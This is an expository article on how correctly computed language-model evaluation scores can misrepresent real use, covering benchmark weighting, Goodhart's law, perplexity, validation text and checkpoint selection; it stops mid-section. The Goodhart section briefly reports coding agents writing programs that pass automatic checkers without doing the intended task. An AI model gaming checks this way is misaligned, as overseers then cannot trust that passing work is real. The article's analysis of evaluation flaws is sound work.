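# Metric misspecification in language-model evaluation: correctly computed scores that measure something other than the intended use

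## How a correct score can measure the wrong thing

Metric misspecification occurs when a correctly computed metric measures something other than what its users need. It is common in language-model evaluation and easy to miss, because the arithmetic is correct and another team that repeats the procedure gets the same result.

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by picking one token after another. Developers fit the model to a large body of text, the training set. They hold out a smaller validation set, which they use during development to compare settings and check whether the model is still improving. The test set should stay unseen until the end. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that statistical theory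 called for locking test sets away, but machine learning researchers published them online for anyone to reuse.

A metric is a rule that turns a model's outputs, or its probabilities, into a number. Examples are the share of right answers and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items together with a metric and a procedure for running them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a European Commission Joint Research Centre review of about 100 critical studies, adds to the definition that the people who use a benchmark take it to represent some task or ability. Most of the problems with correctly computed scores come from that assumption.

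People use evaluation scores to make decisions that vary widely in importance. Engineers watch them during training to decide when to stop and which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one point in its training) to keep. Ordinary users consult rankings to pick a model for daily work, as *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, points out. Companies quote scores when they release models, managers use them to decide what to buy, and forecasters extrapolate from past results. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as carrying systemic risk. Yet the 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than a hundred experts, found that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, discusses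 this finding.

### Two averages

Write r(xᵢ, m) for the points that the scoring rule gives model m on test item xᵢ. The benchmark score is the plain average over the n items:

S(m) = (1/n) · [ r(x₁, m) + r(x₂, m) + … + r(xₙ, m) ]

The deployed use, meaning the real work by real users under real conditions that the score should predict, has an average of its own. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the kinds of case that users meet, p₁, p₂ and so on the share of each kind, and u(c, m) what users gain when model m handles such a case, which can be negative if a bad answer does damage:

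U(m) = p₁ · u(c₁, m) + p₂ · u(c₂, m) + …

Nobody can compute U exactly, so evaluators estimate it with a criterion, a measure of the deployed use that is more direct and usually more expensive than S, such as expert review of finished work. S and U can diverge at four points.

One cause is that every test item has weight 1/n, whatever share of real work it represents. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an economic model of uneven AI performance, Gans (2026) compares an AI model's knowledge to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where the long spans are the weak ones. An engineer who averages the span lengths gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average span length they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If anything over 6 metres is unsafe, the engineer's average is correct but makes the bridge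 look safe when it is unsafe for the walker.

The scoring rule can also make a correct score measure the wrong thing. A rule that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one treats harmless and dangerous mistakes the same. Some rules also give full marks to answers that are mostly wrong. ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s, counted a response as correct if the official label was among a model's five guesses. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the example of a photo labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model that guesses that label plus tiger, pirate, shovel and fan earns full marks, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign earns nothing, though the picture may well show a dog in a street.

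A score also depends on the conditions of the test. The same m appears in both formulas, but a model always runs inside a harness, the software that determines what instructions, files and tools it gets. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) contrasts the bare harness of many coding benchmarks with a programmer's real workspace, which is full of private libraries, house rules and competing tools. Some models handle these better than others, and a benchmark that leaves them out cannot show which. The article also claims that a score carries no information about a use that the benchmark did not test. That is too strong, and hard to reconcile with the article's sensible advice to use scores to weed out weak models.

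Finally, the reported score is often the best of several. Suppose ten models each have a true success rate of 80%, each takes a test of 1,000 items, and their errors are independent. The best of the ten will score about 82% on average, so reporting only that score overstates that model's true success rate by about two points, even though every score is correct. Outsiders can seldom check for such selection. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 prominent benchmarks in which only four came with scripts to replicate their results, and no more than ten had multiple evaluation runs or reported statistical significance.

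### A reversal with every number right

Differences in the items alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are two types of items. Model A solves 90% of type 1 and 40% of type 2, while model B solves 80% of type 1 and 60% of type 2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test with 80% type-1 items | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80% | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76% |
| Use with 30% type-1 cases | 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40 = 55% | 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66% |

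Model A scores 4 points higher than model B on the test but 11 points lower in use. A is the better choice only if type 1 makes up more than two thirds of the work, and B is better if the share is lower. Which model is better therefore can't be determined without specifying the mix of work.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on how much a change in the mix of items can shift a comparison between two models. It places every item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and considers the gap between the models at each point. Let L be the steepest rate at which that gap changes along the scale, and W the average distance the benchmark's items must move to turn its mix into the intended one. The overall difference between the models then shifts by at most L × W, so their order cannot flip if the difference under the intended mix is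 larger than that. In the example, put type 1 at 0 and type 2 at 1. A's lead runs from +10 points to −20, so L is 30. Half of the items must move the full length of the scale, so W is 0.5. The bound is therefore 15 points, which equals the actual change from +4 to −11.

Few users have written down their intended mix of difficulty, so Sun and colleagues compared 25 popular benchmarks against an even spread. In ten of them, items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty scale to match it. An even spread is a neutral default, not anyone's actual workload, so this count doesn't show that a benchmark is wrong for a particular buyer. It shows only that the benchmark strongly favors some difficulty levels, probably not by the buyer's choice. Reweighting does change rankings based on real scores. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) put random weights on the six benchmarks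 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models, and the top model changed in 38% of trials. With weights closer to equal, it still changed in 12 to 19%.

The shares p can also depend on the model, which makes it harder to settle the matter with live data. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, imagines 100 users asking each of two models for a routine email. Both models write a usable draft 90% of the time, but the newer model's drafts are far more often excellent, and users who get an excellent draft are more likely to bring a hard request next. The newer model succeeds on 70% of hard requests and the older one on 30%. In the second round, 80 of the newer model's 90 remaining users ask for something hard, against 10 of the older model's 90, so the newer model's overall success rate is 72.2% and the older model's is 83.3%. A live experiment that counts usable drafts would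 therefore favour the older model, even though it is no better at either kind of request. The probabilities are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. The live metric is at fault here because it leaves out the value of the harder work that users took on.

### Bugs, noise and wrong answer keys

Scores can have other problems that need different repairs. If the program has a bug, it does not compute S as its makers defined it, for example because the grader cut off long answers before scoring them, and fixing the code corrects the score.

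Sampling noise comes from having finitely many items. For a success rate s on n independent items, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is about 1.3 points for 80% on 1,000 items and about 7 points for 80% on the 30 problems of AIME24, a popular mathematics test. Adding items reduces this error but doesn't correct misspecification. With 100,000 items, A's 4-point lead over B would be beyond doubt, but A would still be the wrong choice for the user with 30% type-1 work. Freiesleben and Zezulka say a score is a good estimate of average performance when the test data are independent of the model, randomly sampled from a single population, and sufficiently numerous. All of these conditions can hold even when users' cases come from a different population.

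Wrong answer keys are a borderline case of misspecification, since the program applies the key as written. But a careful reader can find and correct a wrong key without knowing anything about deployment, so it makes sense to treat the problem separately. Wrong keys can persist because benchmark makers rarely revisit labels after release and often copy them, errors included, into later benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical indicator of suspect items. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

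Contamination, by contrast, is a form of misspecification. A test is contaminated when its items or their answers appear in the model's training data or in material the model can look up during the test. The grader works and the answer key is right, but the score partly measures recall of those items, which doesn't help with new ones. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 check of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on problems from the coding-contest site Codeforces. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later.

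### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) attributes the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Strathern (1997). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a more exact definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal G and a proxy M to collapse, and distinguishes four kinds.

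Regressional Goodhart needs only a metric M that is an imperfect proxy for the goal G, so that M = G + noise. Selecting for high M then partly selects for lucky noise. If goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and vary equally across candidates, a candidate 10 points above average on M is expected to be only 5 points above average on G. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact metric can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, calls it the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. I think both are right, because the correction gives the right estimate of 5 points for G but leaves the score on M at 10 points above average. If the noise is equally large for every candidate, the one with the highest score still has the highest expected G.

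Extremal Goodhart is a more serious problem. It occurs when selecting for high scores pushes into a range where the score no longer tracks what it is meant to measure, as when a wind gauge reads low in storms beyond its design limit. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) classifies as extremal Goodhart 2,243 recorded runs in which coding agents wrote programs that passed the automatic checker without doing the intended task.

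In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades doesn't improve their learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, training a model towards length produces longer answers of the same quality.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. In colonial Hanoi, the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats so they could breed.

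Only this adversarial kind requires anyone to work against the metric's purpose. Eriksson and colleagues describe an X-ray classifier that seemed to recognize collapsed lungs but actually recognized the chest drains doctors use to treat them, though no one had set out to cheat. Models A and B perform differently from what their test scores suggest without any optimization, so that reversal is not a Goodhart effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. A metric can be wrong for a use from the start, and optimizing for it may then make things worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tails of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determine whether over-optimizing is merely useless or actually harmful.

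### Level and rank

A metric can be very inaccurate about how good models are and still rank them correctly. The level gap is a model's success rate on the benchmark minus its success rate under the criterion. In the worked example, A's level gap is 80 − 55 = 25 points and B's is 76 − 66 = 10. If both gaps had been 25 points, the benchmark would have overstated both success rates but still ranked the models correctly. The actual ranking is wrong because A's gap is 15 points larger than B's, which is more than A's 4-point lead on the benchmark.

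A ranking is enough for choosing between two models, but a hospital deciding whether a model may answer patients unsupervised needs its absolute score, which is less stable than its rank. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set using the original procedure, models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new images but kept the same ranking. More recent models lost less, whereas years of tuning to the old test would be expected to make them lose more, so small differences in how the images were collected are the likelier cause. In *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, leaving out one source of cases moved individual scores by up to 13.5 points, while the ranking mostly held, with some changes in the middle.

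Agreement among graders has the same limit. In *K-Bench* (2026), three judge models (language models that grade the outputs of other models) scored 1,602 runs of scientific tasks and ordered them almost identically, with a concordance of 0.955, where 1 is perfect. Yet two judges scored two of the nine models above 8, a reference mark on the grading scale, while the third scored none above it. The judges' agreement on order does not show which of them is right about the mark.

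Even the ranking of models is less reliable for language models than it was for image classifiers. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) cites evidence that rankings carry over between test sets only when all the models trained on the same data. Language models train on different and largely undisclosed parts of the internet, so a weaker model may score higher because it trained on more material that resembles the test. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay suggests training every model briefly on the same task-specific data before comparing them. It offers no such fix for benchmarks that merge many tasks into one ranking, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

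## Perplexity as a way to choose between models

Perplexity is one of the easiest scores to obtain. An evaluator calculates it from the model's next-token probabilities on held-out text, without questions, answer keys or graders. Developers use it to compare architectures, training data and settings, often when a model is still too weak to score above chance on harder tests. But most users want correct or useful output, and perplexity measures how much probability a model gave to text that somebody else wrote.

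Researchers noticed years ago that high probability does not guarantee quality. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2015 in which image generators with good likelihood scores produced poor pictures, and work from 2019 in which language models wrote better text when the sampling method did not search for the most probable continuation.

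### From log-loss to bits per byte

Suppose a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next. Its log-loss on that token is −log p, using the natural logarithm. This is 0 if the model was certain, 0.69 if p was 1/2 and 4.6 if p was 1/100. The validation loss L is the average over N held-out tokens, and perplexity is its exponential:

L = −(1/N) · [ log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N ]

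perplexity = e^L

If three tokens get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss L and rises with it, so the two rank models in the same order as long as the tokens are the same.

Often they aren't. Each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Take a passage of 900 bytes (a byte is one letter in plain English text) and two models that both give the whole passage a probability of 2⁻⁸¹⁰. One reads tokens that average 4.5 bytes, so it makes 200 predictions at 4.05 bits each and has a perplexity of 16.6. The other reads single bytes, makes 900 predictions at 0.9 bits each and has a perplexity of 1.9. The two predict the passage equally well, and the difference in perplexity comes entirely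 from the size of the pieces. Evaluators therefore convert to bits per byte, which divides the total by a length that doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes = L / (log 2 × bytes per token)

Both models score 0.9.

Converting to bits per byte gives models a common unit, but two models with equal scores can still differ a lot in ability. In *Breaking the Token Ceiling*, Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained models with over a billion parameters that read either tokens or bytes. Some learned from plain text and some by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's probabilities. After about 1.8 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, the plain token model had the worst bits per byte of the six variants, yet it did better than the four byte variants on most benchmarks. At that budget, their fitted curves put the plain token model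 at about 0.98 bits per byte and 42% average accuracy on six benchmarks, and the plain byte model at about 0.97 and 37%.

Marathe and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the models use computation. A byte model uses almost five times as much computation on the same text, so it processes far less text when total computation is fixed. The problem mostly went away among models with the same tokenizer, since the distilled ones had both lower bits per byte and better benchmark results than their plain counterparts. Bits per byte is therefore much safer for comparing two runs of one design than two different designs.

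### Accuracy and confidence

Log-loss depends on how often a model is right and also on how sure it is. Veličković and colleagues separate the two in a simple case. A model answers questions that have two possible answers. It is right in a share a of them, and it always gives its chosen answer the same probability, 1 − γ, which is its confidence. When the model is right, the correct answer had probability 1 − γ, and when it is wrong, the correct answer had only γ. The average loss is therefore

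L = −a log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) log γ

Some values show how accuracy and confidence trade off:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident | 85% | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Overconfident, after softening | 85% | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Hesitant | 90% | 0.60 | 0.55 |

A developer who selects by perplexity would choose the calibrated model over the overconfident one, although the overconfident one is right more often. Each of the overconfident model's mistakes has a loss of 4.6, against 1.6 for the calibrated model. At a confidence of 0.99, it would need to be right 89% of the time to match the calibrated model's perplexity. If a model is completely confident (γ = 0), a single mistake makes its loss infinite.

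The hesitant model loses for the opposite reason: it is underconfident. It is right 90% of the time but gives its answers a probability of only 0.60, so it ranks behind a model that makes twice as many mistakes. Veličković and colleagues note that a model like this can improve its perplexity by becoming more confident, even if its accuracy drops. They conclude that perplexity tends to favor less confident models. That holds for the first comparison but not for this one, because perplexity penalizes a mismatch between confidence and accuracy in either direction.

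Whether perplexity should penalize overconfidence depends on how the model is used. If a clinic's software passes uncertain cases to a doctor, a model that reports 99% confidence and is wrong 15 times in 100 is dangerous, and the penalty is appropriate. If users see only the answer, the model's confidence doesn't affect them, and accuracy is the better measure.

This simple case is also easy to repair. The third row of the table shows the overconfident model with its confidence lowered to 0.85. Its answers stay the same, but its loss falls to 0.42 and it beats the calibrated model. If every model's confidence equals its accuracy, loss falls steadily as accuracy rises above 50%, so loss and accuracy give the same ranking. Real models are more confident about some answers than others, so one adjustment won't correct their confidence on every answer. But comparing models again after adjusting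 their confidence would show how much of a gap in perplexity comes from confidence rather than from their answers.

Veličković and colleagues used the parity task to test whether such reversals occur in a trained model. In this task, a model reads a string of zeros and ones and must determine whether the number of ones is odd. Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, are known to have trouble with strings longer than those they trained on. The team trained a Transformer on strings of up to 16 bits for 5,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, the correlation between a checkpoint's loss and its score was −0.94, where −1 would be a perfect match between low loss and high score. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with worse loss tended to have better scores. The checkpoint with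 the highest score on these long strings had one of the worst perplexities and was one of the most confident.

This is what one would expect from the formula. Training raises a model's confidence, and on familiar inputs its accuracy rises too. On unfamiliar inputs the model remains confident without being accurate enough to justify it, and its confident mistakes dominate the loss. However, the evidence comes from one artificial task, and the correlation is across checkpoints of a single training run rather than rival models. It shows that the order can reverse when the test differs from the training data, but gives little idea of how often developers encounter this.

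### One wrong token among thousands

Perplexity is an average, so over a long text it can hide a mistake that ruins the result. Veličković and colleagues prove a version of this for a copying task, in which the model reads a string of bits followed by a stop symbol and has to reproduce the string exactly.

The proof starts from a long string that the model copies correctly. Flipping one bit gives a second string. A theorem by Pasten and colleagues (2025) shows that if two inputs of equal length have the same last symbol and differ in a small enough share of positions, the model's output probabilities for them are almost the same. One bit is a small enough share of a long enough string, so the model responds to the second string by writing out the first and gets the flipped bit wrong. Its loss on that bit may be large, but averaging divides that loss by the length of the string, so as the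 strings get longer, the average loss on the failed copy approaches that on the successful one.

Suppose a model gives every correct bit in a string a probability of 0.999, except one, which it gives 0.001. If the string has 1,000 bits, this mistake raises the average loss from 0.001 to 0.008, for a perplexity of 1.008. If the string has 100,000 bits, the same mistake adds only 0.00007 to the average loss.

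The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the kind that reads from left to right, with "compact" position embeddings. Most methods now in use for telling a model where each token stands meet this condition.
- There is an infinite string whose every opening stretch the model copies correctly, always giving the right bit a probability that exceeds 1/2 by some fixed margin.
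- The model always outputs its most probable token. If it samples at random instead, a similar result holds as long as the chance of a random slip over the whole string stays small.
- No probability falls below some fixed minimum, so one mistake can't make the loss infinite.

The second assumption is the most demanding, since real models make mistakes on long inputs of every kind. Veličković and colleagues tested the predictions on a small Transformer trained only to copy, and on Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose Google model with 4 billion parameters. They compared each model's loss on strings of zeros with its loss on strings of zeros that end in a one. In both models, the two losses drew closer as the strings got longer, while the probability of copying the final one correctly fell sharply. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

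The theorem is about one model on two inputs, so it doesn't by itself show that perplexity would rank two models wrongly. A second model that copied both strings, with the same confidence everywhere else, would have a slightly lower loss and rank higher. But this advantage shrinks towards zero, so a tiny difference in confidence on the other tokens can outweigh it. The share of correct tokens would hide the mistake just as well as log-loss does, at 99.9% for the string of 1,000 bits. Neither measure reflects that a copy with one wrong bit is useless to someone who needs an exact copy.

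Ordinary long documents raise the same problem. Fang and colleagues, in *What is wrong with perplexity for long-context language modeling?* (2025), started from evidence that perplexity does not indicate how well models do on benchmarks with long inputs. They attributed this to the averaging in perplexity rather than the logarithm. Most tokens in a long report are predictable from their own sentence, so only a few show whether the model can use something it read many pages earlier. Veličković and colleagues mention a later finding that models kept a low perplexity even though they could not access the relevant information, which fits this explanation.

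Fang and colleagues' replacement, LongPPL, is the tested model's perplexity on only the tokens that depend on distant text. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes how to find these tokens. A reference model predicts each token twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only a nearby chunk of it. The evaluator keeps a token if the reference model predicts it reasonably well with the full text and clearly better than with the chunk alone.

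Suppose 20 of a document's 10,000 tokens depend on distant text, and the probability a model assigns to each of those 20 falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The model's average loss over the whole document rises by only 0.004, which is easy to overlook, but its perplexity on the 20 tokens rises from 1.1 to 10.

The drawback is that the result now depends on only a handful of tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* excluded documents with fewer than ten such tokens because they often gave unstable and sometimes extremely large values. The result also depends on the reference model, because the average excludes tokens that the reference model cannot predict.

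LongPPL is not always a better measure than ordinary perplexity. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares measures of how effective different styles of step-by-step reasoning are, using texts that are short by long-context standards. Two versions of LongPPL reached rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

Some evidence also suggests that distant text helps models predict more than a few tokens. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), doubling the available context made over 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost all settings, and in every setting it made more tokens easier than harder. But this count includes improvements of any size, so it is compatible with Fang and colleagues' view that a few tokens carry most of the information about whether a model can use a long document.

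### The choice of validation text

Developers usually compute perplexity on a held-out part of the training corpus. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on an open model with 80 billion parameters, describes a case where this choice misled the model's developers.

The Yandex team needed to set the learning rate (how far each update moves the model's parameters) and the batch size (how much text goes into each update). They trained smaller models, measured their loss on held-out training documents, and extrapolated to the settings that should minimize the large model's loss. To test the prediction, they did two runs of 2 trillion tokens, one with the predicted batch size and one with half of it, adjusting the learning rate to match. Halving the batch should not have helped if the prediction was right, but the mean benchmark score rose from 63.98% to 64.44%.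 Ten benchmarks improved significantly, one got significantly worse, and 48 showed no significant change. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 59 tests, so ten improvements and one decline are fairly good evidence of a real difference, though the average gain is less than half a point.

The team then ranked models by loss and by mean score on selected benchmarks. Agreement between the two rankings was 42% when they measured loss on held-out training documents. It was 87% with selected web documents, 93% with text from benchmarks and 94% with selected code.

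Yandex doesn't define this agreement score or say how many models were ranked, so the 42% is hard to interpret. If it is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, the usual validation loss did worse than chance. It could also be a rank correlation expressed as a percentage. In Kendall's version, which subtracts the share of pairs in opposite order from the share in the same order, 42% would mean that 71% of pairs agreed. The usual loss would then be a weak but useful guide. On either reading, it did much worse than the alternatives.

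The high figures are also weaker evidence than they appear. Yandex chose the code datasets because they agreed with programming benchmarks, so their 94% is partly a result of that selection. To measure the effect, the team would have to test the datasets on models it didn't use to choose them. The 93% comes from comparing loss on benchmark data with benchmark scores, which are closely related. A mean benchmark score is itself only a proxy for performance on what users will do with the finished model.

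Even so, the new validation sets raised the predicted learning rate from 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ to about 8.2 × 10⁻⁴. In a separate comparison over 2 trillion tokens, the team's final settings raised the average score from 68.6% to 69.1%, with gains in mathematics and small losses in programming. That comparison was with the team's baseline settings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the validation text.

Other developers write new validation text for the purpose. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, used language models to extract the concepts behind questions from 16 benchmarks, retrieved web text on those concepts, filtered out irrelevant passages and rewrote the rest as new explanations and problems. They then trained a model on 2 trillion tokens, switching halfway through to a data mix with more machine-written text. At the switch, the benchmark scores corresponding to a given loss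 on ordinary held-out text changed abruptly. The relation between benchmark scores and loss on the purpose-written text stayed about the same.

They also tested which steps of the procedure mattered by predicting open models' scores on knowledge benchmarks. The typical error was about 2.6 percentage points with the full procedure, 4.8 with the retrieved web text alone, and 8.5 with the benchmark questions and their correct answers. A model can have low perplexity on benchmark text because it was trained on the format, or the very questions, without being any better at the subject. This may explain why that text gave the worst predictions, and it also casts some doubt on Yandex's 93%.

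SuperValid is still circular because its text derives from the same benchmarks used as the criterion, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. They also computed each model's loss per token with its own tokenizer, so their comparisons between model families mix different units, which using bits per byte would have avoided.

A third approach is to keep many validation sets and let the data determine how much each one counts. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, predict a model's accuracy on a benchmark from its losses L₁ to L_N on N different texts:

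accuracy = C + A / (1 + exp(k₁L₁ + k₂L₂ + … + k_N L_N + B))

The weights k differ from one benchmark to the next, so loss on mathematical text can count heavily for a mathematics test and hardly at all for a reading test. The formula predicted all 14 benchmarks with low error, including on data left out of the fitting, but it used more than 200 validation sets, and with so many weights it could fit chance patterns in the data. In a stronger test, Li and colleagues used their method to choose the training data for a much larger model, of 55 billion parameters, and its benchmark results were up to 3% better than with earlier methods. Losses on many validation sets can therefore guide a decision about training, even where the average loss on one text is not informative enough.

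### Where loss does predict results

There is also good evidence in favor of plain validation loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, July 2026) examines what to do when fresh training text runs out. The researchers trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on documents seen once, the same documents repeated many times, or a mixture of the documents and machine-written paraphrases of them. When they plotted results on other tasks against bits per byte on held-out documents, the runs fell on a single curve, whatever the model size and training method. Knowing how a model had been trained did not visibly improve predictions based on its validation loss.

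Half of this result is weaker than it sounds because it compares one log-loss with another, and the two were almost certain to move together. Models this small do little better than chance on tests such as GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks), so Qin and colleagues measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answers. The other half used actual accuracy, averaged over five tests of reading and common sense, and the runs again fell on one curve. The paraphrase runs make this a serious test because they used documents rewritten as tables, question lists and other formats that look quite different from the originals.

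Several differences in what the teams compared can account for most of the conflict with Yandex's 42%. The first is how far apart the models were. The largest model in the July study has over 40 times as many parameters as the smallest, so a developer wouldn't need a metric to choose between them. But a developer setting a learning rate compares runs that are almost equally good. Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points for every 0.1 bits per byte of improvement, and each run lands about 1 point above or below that trend by chance. A plot of the whole range would look like a clean curve, and two runs that differ by 0.1 bits per byte would almost always be in the right order. Two that differ by 0.005 would be in the right order only about 64% of the time.

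The models in the July study also shared an architecture and a tokenizer, and their fresh training text came from the same corpus as their validation text. That removes the problem Marathe and colleagues found between byte and token models, and much of the problem that appeared when the SuperValid team changed the training data. The paraphrases did change the text, but they restated documents from the corpus and the models saw them alongside originals, which may be why the relation held. A developer who adds a new source of data, such as a large collection of code, can't assume the relation will hold.

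Averaging over tasks also makes loss look like a better predictor than it is for any one task. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked at 66 tasks separately. Some improved steadily as models trained, some leveled off and some got worse, and a single loss curve that always falls can't match all of these patterns. They fitted a standard formula that converts average validation loss to accuracy on each task. Even with the true final loss of every run, which no developer would have in advance, the formula picked the better of two training configurations only 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

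Their own method, a small neural network, got 76.6% from the first fifth of each run. It used the model's early scores on the task and its individual token probabilities instead of their average. The token probabilities helped, which supports the view that averaging throws away useful information, but they accounted for only about a tenth of the reduction in prediction error. The rest came from replacing the fixed formula with a network that used the early scores. Adding average loss to those scores brought no benefit. So if a developer cares about one task and their models can already do some of it, testing early versions on that task is likely to be more useful than a better measure of loss.

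## Early stopping and the choice of checkpoint

Developers also use validation loss to decide when a model has trained long enough. When training text is limited, a run goes over it several times, and each full pass is an epoch. At first the model learns patterns that carry over to new text. Later it increasingly memorizes its particular examples, a problem known as overfitting. Early stopping is a simple guard against it:

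1. Hold out a validation set that the model never trains on.
2. At regular intervals, save a checkpoint and compute its validation loss.
3. End the run if the loss has not improved for a set number of checks.
4. Keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss, which is usually not the last one.

Some developers let the run finish as planned and apply only the last step.

In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for 100 epochs on only 75 million tokens. Its validation loss fell until epoch 16 and then rose for the rest of the run. They also trained seven variants on text altered at each pass, for instance by replacing random tokens. All seven had a lower minimum loss than the plain model and a higher average accuracy on five benchmarks, although the variant with the lowest loss came second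 on accuracy. They tested each model at its lowest-loss checkpoint, so their results don't show whether accuracy peaked when loss was lowest.

That matters most in supervised fine-tuning, where a model that has finished its general training (pretraining) learns from example answers how to respond to users. The example sets are small, so developers often train the model on them several times.

### Why loss can rise while answers improve

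Validation loss in fine-tuning depends on the probability the model assigns to each token of a reference answer it did not write, given the question and the preceding reference tokens. Users instead receive an answer that the model wrote from start to finish, which can be good without matching the reference.

Suppose a good answer can begin with "Yes" or "Certainly", and the reference answer begins with "Yes". An early checkpoint gives each of these words a probability of 40% and wrong openings 20%. A later one gives "Yes" 10%, "Certainly" 88% and wrong openings 2%. The later checkpoint produces a wrong opening a tenth as often, but its loss on this token has risen from 0.92 to 2.30 because it has shifted probability from "Yes" to "Certainly".

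Repeated passes also make a model more confident, which can raise the loss even if its answers stay the same, as with the overconfident model in the comparison of accuracy and confidence.

Feeding the model the reference text also hides the consequences of its mistakes. In real use, a model that gets the third line of a calculation wrong has to continue from that error, but during loss evaluation it receives the correct third line before it predicts the fourth. A checkpoint that makes fewer errors at decisive steps can therefore reach the right result more often, even if its average loss is higher.

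Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI encountered this problem with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that their fine-tuned models overfitted on validation loss after one epoch, but that training for more epochs improved both human ratings and the scores of a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The researchers chose the final fine-tuned model by its reward-model score on validation data.

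A year later, Zhou and colleagues found the same thing in *LIMA* (2023). As training went on, perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose, and so did ChatGPT's grades for the model's answers. The team chose checkpoints by hand, using a 50-example validation set. ChatGPT's grades are also a proxy for quality, but the human ratings in the InstructGPT paper make it unlikely that the improvement was only an artifact of automatic grading.

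The choice of checkpoint can make a large difference to a model's score. In *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 15 epochs, had each checkpoint answer 100 held-out questions, and kept the one whose answers a judge model preferred most often after a correction for length. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate set of 805 questions, that checkpoint had a win rate of 29.77%, compared with 16.5% for a checkpoint chosen differently.

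### Is any choice better than the last checkpoint?

These early reports show that a checkpoint with lower loss can give worse answers, but not that testing every checkpoint will lead to a better model than keeping the last one. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) separates these two claims.

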